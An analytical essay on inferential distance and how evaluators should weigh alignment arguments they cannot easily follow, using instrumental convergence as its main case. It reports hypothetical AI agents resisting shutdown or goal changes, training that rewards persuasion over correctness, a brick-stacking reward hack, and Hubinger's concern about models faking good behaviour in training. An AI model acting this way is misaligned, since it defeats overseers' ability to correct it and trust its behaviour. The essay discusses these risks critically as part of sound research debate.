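# Inferential distance and the evaluation of hard-to-explain alignment arguments

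## The problem: an argument the evaluator cannot follow

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the objectives people intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls a system aligned to a party, such as its developer, if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues unintended ones. Some alignment researchers hold views that they think are correct but cannot state briefly. They say a listener would first have to learn a good deal of background, without which even a good argument looks arbitrary. The concepts and steps a listener must learn before seeing what supports an argument are usually called inferential distance, a term from a 2007 essay by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. But someone with a bad argument can also say that listeners lack the background to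 follow it.

The difficulty is sharper in alignment than in most technical fields because much of the argument is about systems that nobody has built yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment stress-testing team at the AI company Anthropic, judged the models of the time pretty well aligned in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but he was still very worried. A person could read through what a model had done and see whether anything was wrong. That method fails once models do work too complex for their overseers to check, and Hubinger did not think the field had really met that problem yet. His colleague Jan Leike made the same point in early 2026 in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, saying that researchers were still working "on easy mode". Both were speaking of the models of their day, and each release changes how much of a model's work overseers can check.

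Experiments supply only part of what an evaluator needs. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies that bear on loss of control, meaning a state in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence, not a probability. None of the 19 scored well on whether its findings carry over to real use, and the team suspects that no responsible experiment on the most dangerous properties could. The studies also cover only systems from mid-2025 or earlier. Anyone deciding before the feared systems arrive therefore has to weigh arguments as well as measurements.

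### Who has to judge

An evaluator is anyone who must act on such an argument. Some evaluators are grantmakers. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from a training programme for alignment researchers, Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. The same notice invites junior fellows to co-lead grant investigations, so the person reading a proposal may be fairly new to the field. Governments fund this work too. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, from February 2026, put the Alignment Project, a research fund, at some £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It also announced the fund's first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The UK AI Security Institute, which helps to run the fund, offers up to £1 million to researchers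 from across disciplines, so someone has to compare a mathematician's proposal with a social scientist's.

Laboratory leaders decide what their own staff work on, and Hubinger first wrote the essay for an audience inside Anthropic. Regulators face a harder decision. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that require assessment, and an office with a limited budget has to decide how much attention this one deserves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this an "evidence dilemma" because a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective measures, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

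Fellow researchers are also evaluators when they review a paper or choose a project, and they often lack the background too. Of the 111 AI experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), 63% had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence".

An argument is legible to an evaluator who can easily understand and check it, and illegible to one who cannot. The same argument may be legible to a reviewer at Anthropic but illegible to a minister, which is why the researcher Wei Dai has leaders and policymakers in mind when sorting safety problems into legible and illegible ones.

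### An example: instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its standard form and credited two earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro with the underlying idea. Many people who work on alignment find the thesis close to obvious. A newcomer who lacks several pieces of their background knowledge may well mistake it for a claim that computers want to live, and dismiss it.

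*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. An agent values its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals only because they help with something else. None of this requires feelings. In Bostrom's example, nobody has a drive to file a tax return, but people with all sorts of aims file one because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly all of those aims.

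Suppose a robot's only final goal is to fetch coffee, and it chooses among plans by how likely each is to end with the coffee fetched. A plan in which someone switches the robot off halfway scores badly, so the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though it places no value on its own survival. Similarly, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible should expect fewer paperclips if someone rewrites it to want as few as possible, so it has a reason to prevent that change to its goals.

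Optimisation means searching through many candidates for the one that scores highest on some measure. The training process searches through possible versions of an agent, and the agent then searches through plans. Newcomers easily confuse these two searches. Either can find something that scores well but that nobody wanted. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) retells a case in which researchers wanted a system to stack a red toy brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top. The system learned to stand the red brick on end instead.

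Training a system to have the right goals is difficult because developers do not write goals into a modern AI system. They reward behaviour, and training can produce any goal that leads to the rewarded behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin which was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not distinguish between the two goals. Developers can also reward the wrong behaviour. In another experiment Bengio and colleagues cite, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that an answer was correct but no better at producing correct answers.

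Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This is his answer to a newcomer who might expect a sufficiently intelligent system to see that a goal is foolish and drop it.

### Understanding the thesis and believing it

Most of these ideas are prerequisites, concepts a person needs to understand the claim. Premises are statements that must be true for the claim to hold. Orthogonality is both a prerequisite and a premise. Some well-informed people understand every prerequisite and still reject a premise.

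Thorstad is one of them. He objects to an inference Bostrom makes within a single sentence, from the claim that certain means would help with a wide range of goals to the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Thorstad accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that power is useful for many goals, but replies that this does not settle what an agent will do, because agents usually care about several things at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The argument for catastrophe also requires agents that would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad grants that training goes wrong in cases like the brick, but thinks that no known case goes wrong to nearly that degree, and that many of them involve very simple systems.

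Tarsney is more sympathetic. Using a formal model of an agent that maximises expected utility, he finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. But the claim may not predict much, since without knowing an agent's final goals one often cannot say which of its options gives it more power. The prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. To complete the case for catastrophe, Tarsney says, one would still have to show that developers cannot be very confident, before releasing an agent, that they have trained out its tendency to seek power, and that a power-seeking agent with superhuman abilities would be disastrous for humanity.

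Hubinger expects that long training on tasks such as running a business will favour agents that gather resources and protect their goals, by faking good behaviour during training if necessary. In the discussion under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso answered that most mathematically possible agents would do this, but that developers start from models trained on human writing, not from the set of all possible agents. He thinks these models will accept correction if they are trained to. Hubinger agreed that this broadly describes current models, but was worried about heavy training on objectives that directly reward acquiring resources, because a model will not score well on them unless it acquires resources, whatever else it is like.

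None of these four people (Thorstad, Tarsney, Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso) lacks the background, and they disagree. That matters for what comes next.

### "You lack the context"

An evaluator who objects to a claim of this kind may be told that the objection fails because they lack background. We call this reply the appeal to missing context. A similar reply appears in the comments on Hubinger's essay. Hubinger had written that choosing between what the model Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what an average human would want would be a close call, and that he would probably pick Claude. One commenter replied that the model had covered "not more than one millionth" of the distance to such a standard. Asked why, the commenter gave a single dense sentence of reasons, raised the question of why anyone should believe it, and answered: "That won't easily fit in a comment; start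 reading". The commenter then gave a short reading list that included an entire book.

The reading list has three possible explanations. The reasoning may be sound but hard to convey, in which case the list is the shortest honest answer. Or the reasoning may be weak, and the list keeps critics busy or sends them away. Weak reasoning that survives this way is sheltered reasoning, and a person can shelter it unintentionally, sincerely believing that every critic has missed something. The third explanation, which is easy to overlook, is that the reasoning is sound and would fit in a page or two, but its holder explains it badly.

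Instrumental convergence shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether someone lacks context or has a serious objection. Someone who objects that computers do not want to live has missed something, and the tax return example clears it up in a minute. Someone who objects that people find money useful but do not rob banks has missed nothing, since Thorstad, who knows the literature well, builds a paper on that point. "You lack the context" is a fair reply to the first objection but evades the second, and a newcomer cannot easily tell which kind he has made. Poor explanations add to the difficulty. Thorstad collects several recent scholarly definitions of instrumental convergence that cover only the usefulness of certain means. A reader who had seen only those definitions would find no argument that agents will pursue those means, even if a good one exists.

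The three cases call for different responses. A bad explanation costs an afternoon and a better writer. Reasoning that is sound but hard to convey may call for months of study, or for some check that does not require following it. If the reasoning is weak, the months are a waste. (Sound reasoning can still lead to a false conclusion, as a careful weather forecast can, so even a perfect test for soundness would leave some risk.)

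### Odds and likelihood ratios

A little arithmetic helps in comparing such possibilities. Suppose a woman wonders whether her neighbours are away. From their habits, she puts the odds that they are away at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Then she notices that their drive is empty. It is empty nine days in ten when they are away and three days in ten when they are at home. An empty drive is therefore three times as probable if they are away (0.9 / 0.3 = 3), and this number is called the likelihood ratio. She multiplies her old odds by the ratio to get new odds of 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. If the drive were empty equally often in both cases, the ratio would be 1 and her odds would not change.

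She can multiply in another observation the same way, but only if it is separate evidence. If she also sees dark windows in the evening, multiplying the two full ratios would overstate what she knows, because a dinner across town would explain both the missing car and the dark windows.

The reasoning about the empty drive also applies to the appeal to missing context. Here the two hypotheses are that the argument is sound, whether or not it is well explained, and that it is weak. People with sound views that are hard to convey will often make the appeal because it is true, and people with weak views will often make it because it ends the conversation. If both groups make it about equally often, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the appeal should hardly move an evaluator in either direction. The evaluator has to find other observations that are more probable if the argument is sound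 than if it is weak, and that a person without the background can make. The question is what those observations are, how much they can establish, and how to decide when they run out.

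## What inferential distance is, and what it is not

People use the phrase "inferential distance" for several different problems. An evaluator who wants to check whether he lacks the context for an argument therefore has to know what inferential distance measures and what else can make an argument hard to follow.

### The 2007 essay

Yudkowsky wrote *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* in October 2007 to explain why scientists so often fail to get through to lay audiences, and even to scientists in other fields. His explanation starts with hunter-gatherers, who lived in bands of at most 200 people and had no writing, so everyone in a band knew much the same things. Someone who had found an oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis is or why water is worth having. An explainer had at most one new concept to get across.

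Yudkowsky argues that in such a band, anyone who made a claim without visible support was probably a liar or an idiot, and anyone who could not see something obvious was probably being difficult. If human instincts formed under those conditions, explainers and listeners today will both expect an explanation to take only one step. The explainer goes back one step when the listener needs two or more, so the listener hears an unsupported claim and thinks less of the explainer.

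His example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist sees at once why this is a strong argument, because he knows how simple theories kept succeeding from Newton to Einstein. A listener who does not know that history finds the point mildly interesting, but not much help with office politics or a broken car. When the biologist treats it as decisive, the listener concludes that the biologist is infatuated with a theory. The biologist concludes that non-scientists are idiots, and neither notices that the listener has no reason yet to give simplicity so much weight.

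Yudkowsky advises explainers to start from what the audience already knows or accepts, and to support each further step in a way the audience can see. They should also avoid showing that they give a point more weight than the audience has been given reason to. He warns that explainers who hint that they are a dozen steps ahead of the audience, or that they have special background it lacks, will only sound condescending.

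That warning conflicts with how people now use the term. Yudkowsky expects the explainer to do most of the work, so someone who answers an objection with "you lack the context" is doing what he advised against, even if the claim is true. The person may not be bluffing, though, since the reasons may really take a book to explain.

The evolutionary story is a conjecture. Yudkowsky says he thinks it explains a lot, but he offers no test of it. Such stories are easy to invent. In the comments under the essay, one reader proposed that children evolved to believe whatever adults tell them, and the thread soon contained the opposite story, in which children should be the sceptics. Explanations could fail in the way Yudkowsky describes even if hunter-gatherers had nothing to do with it.

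Another commenter offered a reason for resisting distant claims that does not depend on human prehistory. Some people who talk over our heads have discovered something true, but believing all of them would leave us open to humbug, because we cannot tell truth from humbug when we are many steps away. This seems right. An evaluator who refuses to accept a claim until someone has laid out the steps may therefore be following a sensible policy rather than an evolved reflex.

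### Counting what a listener lacks

Contributors to LessWrong, the forum that now hosts the essay, treat inferential distance as a number of steps or concepts. Acton (2017), in *An intuitive explanation of inferential distance*, makes this more exact by drawing beliefs as nodes in a network where some depend on others. In Acton's example, one speaker wants to convince another that apples grow on trees, discovers that the other has never heard of trees, and has to explain trees first.

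In Acton's network, one belief depends on another for its truth. For judging arguments it is better to let the arrows stand for understanding, so that prerequisites stay separate from premises. Draw a node for every concept or step of reasoning in an argument. Draw an arrow from one node to a second if a person must grasp the first before being able to grasp the second. Now let *P* be all the nodes from which arrows lead to the conclusion, directly or through other nodes, and let *K* be all the nodes that a given listener already has. The listener's inferential distance is

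*D* = *P* − *K*,

meaning everything in *P* that is not in *K*. The size of *D* is the number of nodes in it. Its depth is the number of nodes on the longest chain of arrows inside it. A listener for whom *D* is empty can see what supports the conclusion, and may still reject it because a premise looks false.

*P* is specific to an argument, and several arguments can support the same conclusion. A good teacher often shortens the distance by finding a different argument. So a person who says that a view takes a book to explain is describing only the arguments they know.

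Suppose customs officers at an airport scan 100,000 suitcases, of which 100 contain contraband. The scanner flags 95% of the suitcases with contraband and 2% of the others, which comes to 95 suitcases with contraband and 1,998 without. Fewer than one flagged suitcase in twenty therefore contains contraband. An officer writes this in a memo in local slang: "Most pulls on the night line are clean, however sharp the eye." Two people who have all the numbers read the memo.

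The first is an actuary who has never worked at an airport. She does this sort of arithmetic every day, but she doesn't know that a pull is a flagged suitcase, that the night line is the belt for late arrivals, that clean means free of contraband, or that the eye is the scanner. She lacks four nodes, and none depends on another, so the depth is 1.

The second reader is a customs officer who knows the slang perfectly well and lacks three steps of reasoning:

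1. "The scanner flags 95% of suitcases with contraband" describes only those suitcases, and leaves open what share of the flagged ones contain any.
2. To find that share, one must count the flagged suitcases of both kinds, multiplying each rate by the size of its group.
3. A low rate in a huge group can therefore produce more flagged suitcases than a high rate in a tiny one.

He can only understand the three steps in order, so the three nodes he lacks have a depth of 3.

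The actuary's gap is larger, with four terms to learn, but the officer's is deeper, because its three steps build on each other. A glossary will close the actuary's gap in a minute. She can learn the terms in any order and from four different people, and one wrong definition doesn't affect the other three. The officer has to take the steps in sequence, and a mistake in the first spoils the next two, possibly without anyone noticing. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared knowledge to the technology tree in a computer game, where a player has to unlock the early items before the later ones. A funder can cover a wide, shallow gap by phoning several specialists, but a deep one needs a single person who goes through it in order.

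The officer may also already believe that a scanner that catches 95% of contraband is right about 95% of what it flags. The explainer then has to correct that belief before adding a new one. Acton observes that adding a belief that conflicts with nothing is often much easier than replacing one. In his example, the second speaker denies that there are trees and calls the apple tree an unusually large fern. A newcomer who thinks instrumental convergence is the claim that computers want to live has the same difficulty as the officer.

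Neither size nor depth reflects this, or the fact that some nodes take a sentence to explain and others take a year. *D* is more useful as a list than as a number. Someone who appeals to missing context in good faith ought to be able to name a few items on that list.

### How well explainers judge their listeners

Yudkowsky's claim that people underestimate these distances is empirical, and psychologists had already tested something close to it. Elizabeth Newton ran the best-known test for her doctorate at Stanford in 1990. She asked some participants, the tappers, to tap the rhythm of a song from a list of 25 well-known ones while a listener tried to name it. Tappers expected listeners to name about half the songs. The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners* reproduces a popular account in which listeners named three of 120 songs, or 2.5%. Tappers hear the tune in their heads as they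 tap, but listeners hear only the knocking. Newton's study never appeared in a journal, and most people know it second-hand, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, did measure the effect, and with money at stake. They showed 51 business students reports on eight real companies and asked them to predict each company's earnings for 1980. Later they showed other students the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and paid them for guessing what the first group had predicted. The right approach was to ignore the extra figure. The model for how far people fail at this is

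guess = *w* × (actual earnings) + (1 − *w*) × (first group's prediction).

If *w* is 0, the informed student ignores what he knows. If *w* is 1, he assumes that everyone else knew it too. Suppose the first group predicted $3.00 a share and the company earned $4.00. A student who guesses that the first group said $3.40 has a *w* of 0.4.

Informed students' guesses of the first group's predictions leaned towards the true earnings, while students who had not seen the true figure made no consistent error. Telling students after each guess how far off they had been did not reduce the bias. When informed students traded assets whose payout was the first group's prediction, their bias fell by about half, apparently because the less biased traders had some idea that they were less biased and traded somewhat more. The samples were small, with nine traders in each of two markets and 32 students working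 alone, and the difference between the market and the individuals was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The failure of feedback is discouraging for people who explain things for a living. Camerer and colleagues add that the curse makes a person's expertise seem more widely shared than it is, which hides the need to pass it on.

The standard experiment on ordinary speech is Keysar and Henly (2002), *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*. Forty speakers read ambiguous sentences aloud to a listener, trying to convey one particular meaning. In "Angela shot the man with the gun", for instance, either Angela or the man may have the gun. The speakers knew the sentences were ambiguous. According to the Chicago Maroon, the student newspaper at the psychologists' university, speakers thought they had been understood 72% of the time, but listeners understood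 them only 61% of the time.

News accounts made this sound worse. Both the Chicago Maroon and Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, reported that when speakers thought they had been understood, they were wrong 46% of the time. That doesn't fit the other figures, which do fit if speakers believed they had succeeded in 46% of the cases where the listener had misunderstood, and believed they had failed in 12% of the cases where the listener had understood, since 0.39 × 0.46 + 0.61 × 0.88 comes to 0.72. In that case, speakers who thought they had been understood were wrong about one time in four, which is still a lot for people who had been warned.

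The result has held up. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (Lau et al., 2022), a preregistered study, tested 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers on 12 phrases, each with four possible meanings. Listeners picked the right meaning 44% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Speakers thought the figure was 70%, and listeners thought it was 85%. Americans who knew no Chinese also heard the recordings. They got 35% right and believed they had got 65%.

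This second half matters more for an evaluator, who is the listener. Listeners' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.17 among the Mandarin-speaking listeners. Partial familiarity with a language seems to increase overconfidence. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026) played Italians ambiguous remarks in Spanish or in a Chinese dialect, with a translation on the screen, and asked what the speaker had meant. The Italians were right 40% of the time in Spanish and no better than chance in the dialect, yet they overestimated themselves more in Spanish. Mandarin speakers overestimated themselves more in the Chinese dialect. Alignment arguments use everyday words such as "goal", "agent" and "power", so outsiders may similarly overestimate how well they understand them. This is a guess, since Ren and colleagues tested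 languages and not technical vocabularies.

Attempts to replicate a related result found smaller effects. In a 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom, participants read about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes out. While she is away, her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges the containers so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants who knew that the violin was in the red container gave a 34% chance that Vicki would look there first. Those who knew only that the sister had moved it gave 23%. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven versions with a total of 3,074 people. They found an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original, and doubted that an effect so small matters much in real life. *Replication of study ‘The curse of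 knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs’* (Abutto, 2023), a student project, found a gap of about 3.5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero with roughly 250 people in the comparison.

Psychologists also disagree about why speakers overestimate how well they are understood. Keysar and Henly played their recordings to 37 people who knew the intended meanings, and these overhearers put the listeners' success at 56%, a little under the true figure. If knowing the answer were the whole cause, they should have been as overconfident as the speakers. Keysar attributed the speakers' overconfidence to the mental effort of speaking and to their awareness of every pause and stress they had used. Fay, Page and Serfaty (2010), in *Listeners influence speakers’ perceived communication effectiveness*, found that speakers overestimated themselves only when a listener was present, which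 suggests a social cause. Lau and colleagues note that listeners overestimate too, although they have no inside knowledge to bias them.

The finding that speakers overestimate how well they are understood therefore looks solid, but the usual explanation of it is at best incomplete. How far it applies to conversation is less certain, because people who are talking can ask questions and correct misunderstandings, though they don't always manage to. Lau and colleagues cite a hospital study of junior doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of patients, the incoming doctor did not identify what the outgoing doctor considered the most important information, yet both thought the handover had gone well.

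Each of these experiments withholds a single item from the listener, such as a song title, a number or an intended meaning, so none of them tests a listener who is several concepts away from a conclusion. They suggest that people who understand something tend to misjudge how it sounds to people who do not. This tendency makes it more likely that a researcher with a good argument has explained it badly, but it is not evidence that the argument is good, because a researcher with a bad argument will overrate his clarity just as much. If the overhearer result can be trusted, the best judge of an explanation's clarity may be a colleague who knows the argument but is not presenting it.

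### Other reasons an argument is hard to follow

Someone who says an argument is hard to explain because the audience lacks context is blaming inferential distance. There are at least five other possible explanations, and an evaluator who mistakes one for another will put effort into the wrong remedy.

| Source of the difficulty | What stands in the way | What would cure it |
|---|---|---|
| Inferential distance | Concepts and steps the evaluator has not learned | Teaching, in the right order |
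| Tacit skill | An ability that its holder cannot put into words | Practice alongside someone who has it |
| Jargon and poor exposition | The wording, more than the ideas | A better writer |
| Secrecy | Material the holder will not release | Disclosure, at least to a reader the evaluator trusts |
| Deep disagreement | Basic commitments that the two sides do not share | Possibly no argument at all |
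| Vagueness | An idea that is not yet definite in anyone's mind | Making the idea precise, or dropping it |

**Tacit skill.** The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. For example, we can recognise a face among thousands but cannot say how. The sociologist Harry Collins saw the same thing in physics when he followed laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser in the early 1970s. He found none that had succeeded from published papers alone. The ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

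Senior researchers often claim a tacit skill of this sort, such as a sense of which alignment proposals will fail, and they may well have it. But an outsider can normally check the results of a tacit skill, as Collins could see whether a laser worked. A sense of how future AI systems will behave produces far fewer checkable results, so the outsider has less evidence for judging whether a researcher has it.

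**Jargon and poor exposition.** Chris Olah and Shan Carter, then machine learning researchers at Google, named this problem in their 2017 essay *Research Debt*. A field accumulates research debt when its researchers keep publishing without going back to digest what they have published. Poor explanations, clumsy notation and half-finished ideas pile up, and every newcomer has to work through them. Olah and Carter propose distillation, which means working seriously to find the clearest way to put an idea, and they complain that research communities give little credit for it.

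Debt adds nodes to the graph that aren't needed to reach the conclusion, such as a second name for the same concept or the history of an abandoned approach. A newcomer has to cover this avoidable distance as well as the necessary distance. Insiders find it hard to tell the two apart because they had to learn both. The scholarly definitions of instrumental convergence that Thorstad collected look like a case of debt, since they leave out whether agents will pursue the useful means. Obscurity is sometimes deliberate, but most of it can be explained without assuming intent.

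**Secrecy.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its new results private unless it specifically decided to publish them. It was worried that some results might speed up the development of dangerous AI, and it wanted its researchers to think without first asking whether an idea was safe to share. Even an outsider with all the necessary background knowledge would have had almost nothing to evaluate. Two years later MIRI said that this research programme had largely failed. Studying harder would not have helped a funder predict that, but a confidential reading by someone the funder trusted might have.

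**Deep disagreement.** The philosopher Robert Fogelin claimed in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) that argument works only against a background of shared beliefs and preferences. When that background is in dispute, as he thought it was over abortion, each side's reasons carry no weight with the other, and argument cannot settle the matter. Some philosophers think this is too pessimistic, because the two sides can still look for common ground or suspend judgement.

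Yudkowsky's example may be partly of this type. A commenter under the essay pointed out that a creationist can fully understand what "simplest explanation" means and still think that "God did it" is simpler. Such a listener lacks nothing in *P*. Most disputes in which the listener understands everything are shallower. For example, Thorstad and Bostrom disagree about whether agents will seek power merely because it is useful, and both could in principle change their minds after watching how capable agents behave.

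**Vagueness.** Sometimes nobody has the missing concept, not even the person who keeps using the term. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this kind of worry about some of Yudkowsky's abstractions in 2021. Vagueness is the hardest of the five to tell from inferential distance, because in both cases the listener cannot see what supports the claim and the speaker sincerely feels that something does. More teaching is not a reliable test, because it shrinks a real distance but can also make people fluent enough in a vague term to feel they understand it. A better test is to ask whether the concept applies to particular systems. Someone with a definite concept can usually answer, and will give the same answer a month later.

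A vague concept may still be worth keeping. Before the chemist Joseph Black distinguished heat from temperature in the eighteenth century, people confused the two, yet they were talking about something real. But an evaluator should not pay for months of study to learn a concept that its proponent has not yet worked out. The money would be better spent helping the proponent work it out.

Real cases usually combine inferential distance with other obstacles. A research programme can be partly secret and badly written up, and also rest on concepts that take a year to learn. The claim that a view *cannot* be stated briefly is therefore much stronger than the claim that nobody has yet done so. It is true only if every route to the conclusion, including those no one has looked for, would still be long without the secrecy and bad writing.

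## The argument that some correct alignment views cannot be stated briefly

A researcher who says a view cannot be explained briefly has an excuse not to try, so that claim needs its own argument.

### Three things the phrase can mean

Someone who says that a view cannot be stated briefly may mean that the conclusion takes too long to state, that its support does, or that a listener who hears the support cannot check it. These are separate problems, and not all of them apply to instrumental convergence.

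Its conclusion fits in a sentence, and much of its support is also short. The coffee robot example takes a few lines. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book for general readers, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make a related point in even fewer. They write that a future full of flourishing people is not the most efficient way to fulfil strange alien purposes, so an AI with such purposes would not create one, and add, "In a sense, that's all there is to it." Collier quotes the passage in *More Was Possible*, a review from September 2025.

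The argument is harder to check than to state. It applies only if the systems that developers train choose plans as the robot does, by how well each plan serves a fixed goal. Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso, who both know the field, each stated their disagreement about something close to this in a few sentences. Neither could settle it, because it depends on what heavy training will do to models that nobody has trained yet. A minister who spent a year learning every prerequisite would be unable to settle it either, so it is wrong to tell the minister that the obstacle is the argument's length.

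Unlike claims about future AI systems, some mathematical results are easy to check even when the argument behind them is long. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) brought up the general number field sieve, an algorithm for factoring very large numbers. Its invention took many steps, each of which only a few specialists could have made, but the starting idea is simple. For example, 91 can be factored by writing it as 100 − 9, or 10² − 3², which equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), or 7 × 13. The sieve looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number to be factored. Understanding why this search is fast takes advanced algebra, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors.

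### The premises

The case for illegible but correct views usually runs like this:

1. Some conclusions in alignment depend on several concepts that most evaluators lack.
2. An analogy that replaces those concepts loses the support or invites the wrong objection.
3. Evaluators give any one argument little time.

Therefore some sound views will look unsupported to most evaluators.

The argument has two gaps. First, its premises don't establish that any of the conclusions in question is sound. That is a modest assumption to add, since it would be strange if every view that needs a lot of background were wrong. The second gap is more serious, because analogies are only one way to be brief. An explainer can also use an experiment, a worked example or an order of presentation that nobody has tried. The premises can therefore show at most that hurried listeners will miss some good arguments as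 people now explain them, not that better explanations are impossible.

The conclusion also applies to only some correct alignment views. A funder who accepts it still can't tell whether a particular proposal is correct, because a weak view would look unsupported too.

### Concepts that evaluators lack

Instrumental convergence, with its two kinds of goal and two kinds of search, is a fair example of premise 1. More evidence comes from Leticia García Martínez (2025), who describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* her meetings with members of the UK's parliaments on behalf of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. She judged 80–85% of them to be only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of tools such as ChatGPT. One was confident that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable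 risks, because "That is what boards are for!" Some people she met assumed that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers.

Most of these gaps are shallow, however. García Martínez answers the idea about evil machines in one sentence, saying that a system can correctly infer that its developer's intended strategy is not the best one for its own long-term goals. Premise 1 requires deep gaps. Yudkowsky thinks some exist, and has compared the learning they require to doing homework exercises.

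An obvious objection is that many deep scientific ideas have short, fair statements. Darwin needed a long book to present the evidence for natural selection, but a twelve-year-old can follow the idea itself: living things vary, their offspring inherit some of the variations, and more are born than can survive, so the variations that help will spread. A defender of premise 1 can reply that we remember the ideas that turned out to have short statements, and that these statements often came late, after other people had spent years simplifying the ideas. The defender can add that Victorian readers could see what selection does by looking at pigeons and racehorses. These replies seem reasonable, but they help explain why alignment has no short statement so far and do little to show that it can't have one.

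Dai's post itself gives some reason to doubt the stronger claim. Dai was amazed that nobody had written down an argument "this simple and obvious (in retrospect)" after two or three decades of serious discussion of AI risk. (A commenter thought that a 2023 talk by the researcher Buck Shlegeris already contained its core.) If Dai is right that the argument matters, an important idea could have been stated briefly all along, and someone only had to write it down.

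### Dai's illegible problems

Some AI safety problems are legible to company leaders and policymakers, who will probably hold back deployment while those problems remain open. Other problems are illegible to them, so they may well deploy a system without a solution. Dai therefore concludes that work on highly legible problems can have low or even negative value.

Suppose that leaders will deploy as soon as they see no open problems, and that the problems they can see will take eight years to solve. If another problem, which they cannot see, will take ten, they will deploy two years too early. If new researchers cut the eight years to six, leaders will deploy four years too early, and the researchers' work will have made things worse. Dai thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait until it is solved.

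Several commenters doubted that leaders delay releases over any problem. About a week after the "MechaHitler" incident with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Dai answered that the argument still holds for problems that would delay a release, such as a model that helps people build bioweapons on demand. That reply limits the argument to fewer problems. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic would be unlikely to delay a model because the document describing its intended behaviour was mediocre, so improving that document would not bring the release forward. The same commenter argued that problems tend to become easier to work on as they become legible, for instance because researchers can demonstrate them in experiments.

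But it matters more to an evaluator whether any important illegible problems exist, and readers repeatedly asked Dai for examples. One warned that a cynic would sum up the post as "Navel-gazers think it's essential to navel-gaze." The same reader asked for an example of a problem that had once looked like navel-gazing and now looked obviously important.

Dai answered that the post stayed abstract because examples are tricky by nature. If Dai named a problem that seemed real but was illegible to most people, most of them would fail to understand it or would dismiss it, and the discussion would go off topic.

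If readers without the background would dismiss even a real problem, their dismissal is weak evidence that the problem is unreal. But they would dismiss an imaginary problem about as readily, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a dismissal that Dai predicted is not evidence for the problem either. Dai's answer also doesn't show that any such problems exist. It is a decent reason to leave examples out of one short post, but as a general policy it would prevent anyone from examining the claim.

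Dai did not make it a policy. The same answer linked to a thread of examples, and a few days later Dai published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list built up over years of writing. A minister could understand parts of it at once, such as the worry that AI will manipulate people, or that the power it gives someone will corrupt them. Other entries make sense only after a good deal of philosophy, such as the possibility of influencing universes vastly larger than our own. Dai says some of the problems have become more legible over time, which is the kind of history the sceptical reader wanted. A detailed account of one such case would be more useful than the rest of the list.

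The list also shows that "illegible" covers more than inferential distance. One commenter on the original post distinguished conceptually remote problems from those that will affect only future systems, those that people frame wrongly, and those that are emotionally or politically inconvenient. The warning about power is easy to follow but unwelcome to the powerful. Teaching them more concepts would not help much, so entries like this do not support premise 1.

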